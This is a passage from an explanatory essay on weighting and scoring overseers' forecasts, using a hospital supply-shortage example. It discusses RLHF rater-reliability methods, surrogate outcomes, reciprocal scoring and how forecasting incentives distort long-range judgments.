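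Estimating the weight from n independent past cases adds roughly 1/n of the combined error, including the part nobody could avoid. If the unavoidable part at three years is 36, the combined error is about 69, and estimated weights begin to outperform equal weights after about 20 finished forecasts. At one month the errors are smaller and the judges differ more, so about six forecasts would be enough if the unavoidable part were 4.

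Twenty forecasts are a lot to collect when each looks three years ahead. The hospitals could collect them at once by asking about 20 suppliers, but if a port strike delays all 20, the results count for little more than one independent case. The hospitals would also have to wait three years for those results.

When the judges are similarly accurate, improving on equal weights takes even longer records. If the pharmacist's best weight were 0.55 instead of 0.23, equal weights would add only 0.13 to the error, and the hospitals would need more than 500 cases to do better. Equal weights are therefore a sensible start when records are short or nobody has a strong reason to think one judge is better.

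The hospitals can compromise by moving part of the way from equal weights toward the estimated ones. Because the extra error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight, going halfway achieves three quarters of the improvement. A weight of 0.365 for the pharmacist at three years gives a combined error of 34.2, compared with 37 for equal weights and 33.2 for the best ones. As the record grows, the hospitals can move closer to the estimated weights.

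Estimated weights can also fail when an organisation has no outcomes to check judgments against and instead infers overseers' reliability from how much they agree with each other. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) tested a standard method of this kind, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979. Three simulated raters answered the same multiple-choice questions, one with 90% accuracy and the other two with 10%. The researchers then trained a small language model on the answers.

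On a set of four-choice commonsense questions, training on every answer without weights gave 44.9% accuracy. Majority voting gave 43.0%, and the Dawid–Skene weights gave 19.4%, which is worse than guessing. The estimated weights did worse than no weights on all five sets of questions, because the unreliable majority pulled them toward the wrong consensus. But with real raters, half chosen for being accurate and half for being inaccurate, the same method raised accuracy at spotting personal attacks in online comments from 84.6% to 91.6%.

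The hospitals face this risk with long-range questions, whose outcomes won't be known for years. If three pharmacists share a mistaken view of a supplier and one forecaster disagrees, a method based on agreement will probably rate the pharmacists as reliable and the forecaster as careless.

### Training AI on raters of unequal reliability

Developers who train AI on human ratings have the same problem on a much larger scale, and standard training doesn't correct for it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* describes how this training treats disagreement between raters as noise that will average out to a single fixed preference with enough ratings. The data often don't reliably record who gave each rating, so nobody can weight the raters later.

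Some newer methods correct for how individual raters use a scale. If one rater gives most answers 80 out of 100 and another gives similar answers 50, pooling their scores models an average rater who matches neither. *PEBS* (2026) describes a correction for each rater that moves uncertain estimates toward the group's, much as the hospitals might move a new overseer's weight toward an equal share.

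Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is. Ghiasvand and colleagues assume that a rater of reliability β chooses a given answer out of K with probability

β × (the model's probability for that answer) + (1 − β)/K.

A rater with β = 1 answers according to the model's probabilities, and one with β = 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. If a rater with a low β gives an answer that has a low probability under the model, the formula treats it as a guess, so the answer hardly changes the model.

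On three sets of real ratings where the raters' accuracy varied widely, this method beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 2.9 percentage points over the best alternative. On a fourth set, from trained raters of similar quality, it made no real difference. This matches the arithmetic for two judges, where weighting helps little if the judges are alike.

The method is poorly suited to overseers who only approve or reject. With two possible answers, it is hard to tell a guess from a judgement, and in one experiment training produced a reliability estimate of 0.28 for a rater who was right 90% of the time. The estimates still ranked the raters correctly. The simulated raters made their mistakes independently, so the experiments don't show what happens when several raters make the same mistake.

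A person's reliability can also depend on the subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tried a version that estimates a separate reliability for each rater on each task. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) use the usual RLHF formula for choices between two responses, in which β measures how reliably a person picks the more valuable one. But they give each rater a separate β for each category, such as law or economics. If the responses differ in value by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time and a rater with β = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. To learn as much as possible from a limited number of ratings, Liu, Shi and Sun's method chooses which question to ask next and which rater to ask. The main theory assumes the developers already know each β, though they can estimate it from past ratings.

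Job titles and personal traits are no substitute for such records. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' demographics, psychology and behaviour predicted their inconsistency too weakly to justify screening or weighting raters. Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and topic, which supports keeping separate records for separate kinds of question.

None of these methods lets a rater's reliability vary with the forecast horizon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes models that give each rater one fixed reliability and newer ones that vary it by type of context or by the rater's background. A developer could apply the newer models unchanged by treating "outcome within a month" and "outcome in three years" as two types of context, but would first need ratings labelled with their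 forecast horizon.

The nearest thing to a weight that follows accuracy over time comes from a method with an AI predictor in place of human raters. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes how to train an agent partly on a model's predictions of whether its task will eventually succeed. At each stage of training, the method compares the predictor's Brier score with the score from always giving the current success rate:

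reliability = 1 − (predictor's Brier score)/(Brier score from the success rate alone),

with a minimum of 0. If 80% of tasks succeed, the success rate alone scores 0.16. A predictor that scores 0.08 gets a reliability of 0.5, and one that scores 0.20 gets none. The method combines this with a second measure of how well the predictions track success. When the result is low, training relies on the agent's actual returns instead.

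The weight changes with the stage of training, not the horizon, but the hospitals could calculate the same ratio for an overseer at each horizon. A pharmacist's ratio might be 0.5 for deliveries next month and 0 for shortages in the third year. Because the ratio doesn't include c, the hospitals could use it to decide how far to trust her compared with the base rate, but not how to combine her judgments with those of a particular second judge.

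### Investigating disagreement before averaging it

When a close overseer and a distant one disagree sharply, one may know something the other doesn't, and averaging their judgments would hide this.

The hospitals can tell whether a disagreement is unusual without waiting for outcomes, because they can calculate the typical gap between the two judges directly from the forecasts. The quantity e₁ + e₂ − 2c is also the mean squared gap between those forecasts. In the example, it is 16 at one month and 52 at three years, so the judges typically differ by 4 points when forecasting next month and by about 7 points when forecasting the third year.

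Suppose the pharmacist expects 25% of a supplier's orders to arrive late next month and the forecaster expects 10%. Their forecasts differ by 15 points, nearly four times the usual gap. The best weights would give a combined forecast of 23%, but the hospitals should first ask each judge which fact most affects their forecast. The pharmacist has heard from a driver that the supplier's depot will close for repairs, while the forecaster has read a notice that the repairs are postponed. Calling the supplier to find out who is right would help more than any weighting, because the right figure is near 25% if the depot closes and near 10% if it doesn't.

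At the three-year horizon, a phone call may not settle the matter. The judges might disagree because the pharmacist is thinking of a bad month on her ward and the forecaster is thinking of the average supplier. If sharing facts doesn't resolve this, the hospitals can use the weighted average and record each side's reasons, so they can later check whose were sound.

Judges who nearly agree can still both be wrong. If both have read only the agent's own summary, they may agree because they lack the same information. The hospitals should check whether the judges used different sources before relying on their agreement.

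### Keeping disputes over values out of the weights

A weighting system can treat a difference in values as a lack of skill. The pharmacists and the head office agreed that the two-supplier plan carried a 12% risk of a shortage, but only the pharmacists rejected it, because they gave more weight to harm to patients. About 88% of plans like this one will pass without a shortage. If the hospitals score the verdicts against the outcomes, they will usually mark the pharmacists wrong and gradually give them less say, even though both groups made the same forecast.

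Ghiasvand and colleagues limit their method to questions with a correct answer and contrast the method with research that preserves disagreement on subjective questions. A developer who applied their method to ratings that mix predictions with values could end up treating people with unusual values as unreliable.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, so the designers can overrule them. They may provide evidence about a fact, which makes expertise a good reason to choose one rater over another. Or they may have the authority to decide how a system should behave, as a representative group of the people it affects. Coyne argues that developers should split ratings into separate parts and handle each according to the role that fits it.

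The hospitals should weight forecasts by accuracy when they estimate the chance of a shortage, because that estimate depends on evidence. Judging how much a shortage would matter depends instead on who has the authority to decide, so a pharmacist whose three-year forecasts deserve a weight of 0.23 should still have a full vote on it. Low agreement among the voters is not evidence that any of them is careless.

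The group still needs a rule for reaching one figure. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual default, though some philosophers object to it. Suppose five members put the cost of a shortage at $10 million, $15 million, $25 million, $40 million and $40 million. If each member prefers figures closer to their own, the middle figure, $25 million, would beat any other figure in a majority vote. That cost sets the plan's risk limit at 8%, as before, and the hospitals compare the limit with the weighted forecast.

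## Scoring long-range overseers before the outcomes arrive

An organisation needs track records to choose its judges and decide how much weight to give each one, but a record of three-year forecasts takes at least three years to build. In the meantime, the hospitals can score overseers on questions that resolve sooner, on the consistency of their forecasts, on early indicators of the outcome, or on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. All four scores are substitutes for long-range accuracy, and relying on any of them can lead the hospitals to favour the wrong judge.

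### What makes a long-range forecast checkable

The hospitals will still need the final outcomes, because they have no other way to check whether a substitute measure picked the right judges. Vague wording made many of the old forecasts in Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy impossible to score, and it is only one of the obstacles.

Even a precise forecast can be scored only if the relevant data still exist at the date it predicts for. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to score them, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

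When the hospitals ask whether any ward will go 24 hours without an essential drug before 30 June 2028, they should therefore save the current list of essential drugs, name the stock record they will use to answer the question, and choose someone to rule on doubtful cases. They should also note the base rate for later comparison.

Some outcomes can never be observed. If the hospitals refuse the two-supplier plan, nobody will learn whether it would have caused a shortage. If they accept it and then buy emergency stock because the pharmacist predicted a shortage, her warning may prevent the shortage and make her forecast look wrong. She should state the risk assuming the hospitals take no further action, and they should not count the forecast as an error if they then act on it.

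### Short-range scores on the same subject

The simplest substitute for waiting is to score overseers on questions that close within months and assume that the best will also be best on questions that take three years to resolve. Short-range skill does last, and Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual foresight* that superforecasters outperformed other participants in a geopolitical tournament three years in a row. But they did so on new short-range questions, which doesn't show that they would be better at long-range ones.

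Tetlock and colleagues offer slight evidence that an early lead predicts a lasting one. Specialists' error grew less than half as fast on nuclear weapons, where they already led generalists at five years, as on borders, where they had no lead. However, this compares only two subjects, and generalists' error also grew more slowly on nuclear weapons, so that subject may have been more predictable. Tetlock and colleagues also raise the possibility of a trade-off, in which the best short-range forecasters are so well adapted to normal conditions that a sudden upheaval takes them by surprise.

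In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have since closed. Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

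That result shows that listening only to the most accurate participants would have left the group's view of the long-range risks about the same. It doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of beliefs about 2100. Similarly, Tetlock's specialists on nuclear war scored better than generalists at 10 and 25 years, but put the risk over 100 years at 40%, compared with the generalists' 42%. Before the hospitals spend money on records, they should check whether accurate and inaccurate overseers give similar three-year forecasts. If they do, it hardly matters how the hospitals weight them.

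The participants also differed little in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. A short-range test may therefore be better at screening out weak judges than at ranking good ones. Even the good judges, taken individually, failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

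Experts and superforecasters had similar overall scores, but their accuracy differed by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 10%. On technology for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, both groups greatly overestimated progress, but the superforecasters were closer. These differences seem to support keeping separate scores for each subject. However, the experts expected faster progress in both cases, so each group may have scored better where its general outlook happened to fit.

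Old cases allow a more direct test. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes a project in which forecasters predict the long-run results of randomised trials, partly to learn when they do better than subject experts. The hospitals could similarly show overseers another group's anonymised contracts from five years ago and ask which ones led to shortages. This would test three-year forecasts in an afternoon, although it would miss anything that has changed in the market since.

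### Whether a judge's forecasts fit together

A judge who forecasts several dates can be checked for consistency at once. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The term (1 − f)^T is the chance of getting through every period without the event. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 20% within five years, 50% within ten and 80% within 25. If the risk were constant at 20% per five-year period, the chance would be 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years (two periods) and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25 years (five periods). The forecaster's answers are 14 and 13 points higher than these.

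They applied this test to the forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders, starting from each person's five-year answer. On average, the 10- and 25-year answers differed by 8 points from the formula and by 10 points from a cruder rule that adds up the risk for each period. Most people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10% raised it less for the later dates than the formula requires.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate, because the nuclear specialists were accurate and came closest to the formula. The link is weak, since specialists' gaps from the formula were not reliably smaller than generalists' once both subjects were included. The answer scale also created false inconsistencies. A forecaster who believed in a constant 4% risk every five years had to round it down to 0 for five years, but round 18% up to 20% for 25 years. The formula gives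 0 for 25 years when the five-year answer is 0, so this forecaster would look inconsistent.

A more basic difficulty is that risk can change over time. Suppose the pharmacist puts the chance of a shortage under the two-supplier plan at 1% within one year, 4% within two and 12% within three. Her figures imply yearly risks of about 1%, 3% and 8%, which make sense if the dropped suppliers gradually find other customers. A constant risk of 1% a year would give only about 3% within three years.

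A forecaster can also be right to raise the risk more slowly than the formula does. Suppose half of such plans carry a 20% risk each year and the other half carry none, and nobody can tell which is which. The risk is 10% in the first year, so the formula gives 27% over three years. The correct figure is 24%, because a plan that survives the first year is more likely to be one of the safe ones.

Tetlock and colleagues accept that risk may change in some periods of history, but deny that it changed between 1997 and 2022. Their results don't fit that claim well. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years. From that rate, the formula predicts changes in 41% of cases within 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%. The risk at each border may still have been constant, if a few unstable borders changed early and the rest were nearly safe. But a forecaster who couldn't tell which borders were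 unstable would have done worse by following the formula.

The only firm rule for a series like this is that the chance of an event by a later date can't be lower than the chance by an earlier one. Other gaps between the estimates are a reason to ask the judge what she expects to change. Passing this test is weak evidence of accuracy, since estimates of 1%, 2% and 3% are consistent even if the true risk is ten times as high.

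### Early indicators that stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait to see whether a cancer treatment prolongs life, so they measure whether tumours shrink. An early result that stands in for a later one is called a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogate outcomes into a single prediction of the later result.

The method needs two datasets. The first covers older cases and contains both early results and final outcomes, which researchers use to work out how early results predict final outcomes. The second covers a new programme and contains only early results, for people who took part and people who did not. Researchers use these early results to predict each person's final outcome. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

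Athey and colleagues tested this on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid Riverside's later results and learned the link between early and final outcomes from three other places in California. The table compares the index with the average effect seen so far, both in percentage points.

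| Data available | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After 18 months the programme looked almost twice as good as it proved to be, because its effect later faded. The index accounted for this fading, since some people elsewhere who had found work early had not kept it. But with only three months of data, the index was badly wrong. Athey and colleagues knew 18 months of data was enough only because they had the nine-year results. They propose building a library of indicators that have worked for each kind of programme.

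The index is right under three assumptions: the people in the programme are comparable with those outside it, the programme affects the final outcome only through the early indicators, and the indicators predict the final outcome in the new case as they did in the old ones. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* applied the method to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. It attributes this partly to early data that missed some of the ways the programmes worked. The evidence on whether the error grows with a longer wait was inconclusive.

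The hospitals could build an index from old contracts, using late deliveries, stock levels and the number of other suppliers still offering to sell. Six months into a new contract, they could use the index to estimate the risk of a shortage by the third year, then score each judge by the squared gap between the judge's forecast and that estimate. This would take far fewer contracts than scoring against real outcomes. When the true risk is 12%, outcomes of 0 or 1 scatter around it with a standard deviation of 32 points. If the index scattered by only 5 points and was right on average, the hospitals could tell two judges apart with about a fortieth as many contracts.

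If the index is biased, judges who share its bias will score better. Suppose the hospitals leave out the number of other suppliers, and the index averages 5% for plans whose true risk is 12%. A judge who says 6% will then score better than one who says 12%. This danger is serious for the two-supplier plan, which could keep deliveries punctual for a year while alternative suppliers disappear.

Judges who disagree can help choose the indicators. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who were split over the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with one side putting it at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would close by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The pharmacist and the outside forecaster could likewise each estimate the probability that three other suppliers will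 still offer saline in a year, and say how either answer would change their three-year forecast.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

Some questions have no early indicator, and some have no outcome at all. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully can best match its median by doing the same.

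They tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than a month ahead. They randomly offered each participant a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn at random. The median scores, in standard deviations with lower being better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. This is weak evidence against matching, because that measure penalises people for honestly giving wide ranges.

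The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is a question, such as one with a three-year horizon, where neither the participants nor the panel would face an outcome soon. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so the participants had good reason to expect them to aim at the truth. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, reports that scoring people on such predictions has been almost as effective as scoring them on results, but that it normally requires a large sample of forecasts.

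Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. If both groups put the risk at 5% when it is really 12%, everyone gets an excellent score. Forecasters may all settle for an easy answer, such as the base rate, or friends in different groups may agree on their answers beforehand.

The most serious failure for the hospitals concerns private information. Suppose the pharmacist has heard something from a driver that raises her estimate to 25%, but she expects the other group to say 10%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, her best answer is

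(a × her own estimate + b × the answer she expects)/(a + b),

where a is how much she cares about the truth and b is the size of the reward for matching. If the two are equal, she will say 17.5%, and a larger reward will pull her closer to 10%. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. With five people it is 59%, and outsiders may have no chance at all of hearing what a driver told the pharmacist. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits distant judges who work from public facts, and can punish close judges for the very information that makes them useful.

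Its main advantage is that it can score forecasts about choices nobody makes. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate US Covid deaths with and without various policies. The researchers asked what would happen if the government introduced each policy immediately, because a forecaster who hears only that a mask rule exists may infer that the epidemic has got worse. The hospitals should likewise ask what would happen "if the hospitals sign tomorrow, with everything else as it is today", because "if the hospitals accept the plan" may suggest that the suppliers have passed every check.

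### Rewards that draw overseers toward near questions

Scores also change what overseers do. If the pharmacist's bonus depends on this year's accuracy, she can raise it by spending time on deliveries but not on the third year of a contract. She may also replace the long-range question with a nearer one, approving the two-supplier plan because its first month looks safe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes a similar mismatch in forecasting tournaments, where feedback on long-run questions is slow and good stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find.

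Even on a single question, an ordinary Brier score can reward people for waiting. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. Anna says 70% for the first 50 days and 90% after that, so her average score is 0.05. Ben says nothing until day 51, then says 90%, and gets a better score of 0.01. Some tournaments fill in the missing days with the group's average forecast. If that was 75%, Ben scores 0.036 and still beats Anna, even though only she made a forecast in the first 50 days.

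Schuler and colleagues prefer to fill in the missing days and give later errors more weight, because they consider a mistake less excusable once the question has become easier. In data on 9,694 forecasters, scores that accounted for timing led to different conclusions about who was skilled. Their rule suits tournaments in which people keep updating their forecasts. The hospitals have to decide on the day they sign a contract, so for that decision they should score the forecast each overseer gave that day and record any updates separately.

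Another distortion comes from prizes for the top few places, which encourage people to withhold information and misstate their probabilities, as Sempere and Lawsen point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Suppose ten pharmacists all believe that an order has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and the best score wins a bonus. If nine say 80% and the tenth says 100%, the tenth wins alone four times out of five, although her expected Brier score is worse than theirs (0.20 against 0.16).

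The hospitals can avoid this by paying each overseer according to their own average score rather than their rank. For long-range forecasts, they could pay overseers when they do the work and have someone outside the team rate the logic and factual accuracy of their written reasons, as Karger and colleagues suggest for their method. Good reasons don't guarantee a good forecast, but rating them lets overseers earn something for their forecasts about the third year of a contract before that year arrives.
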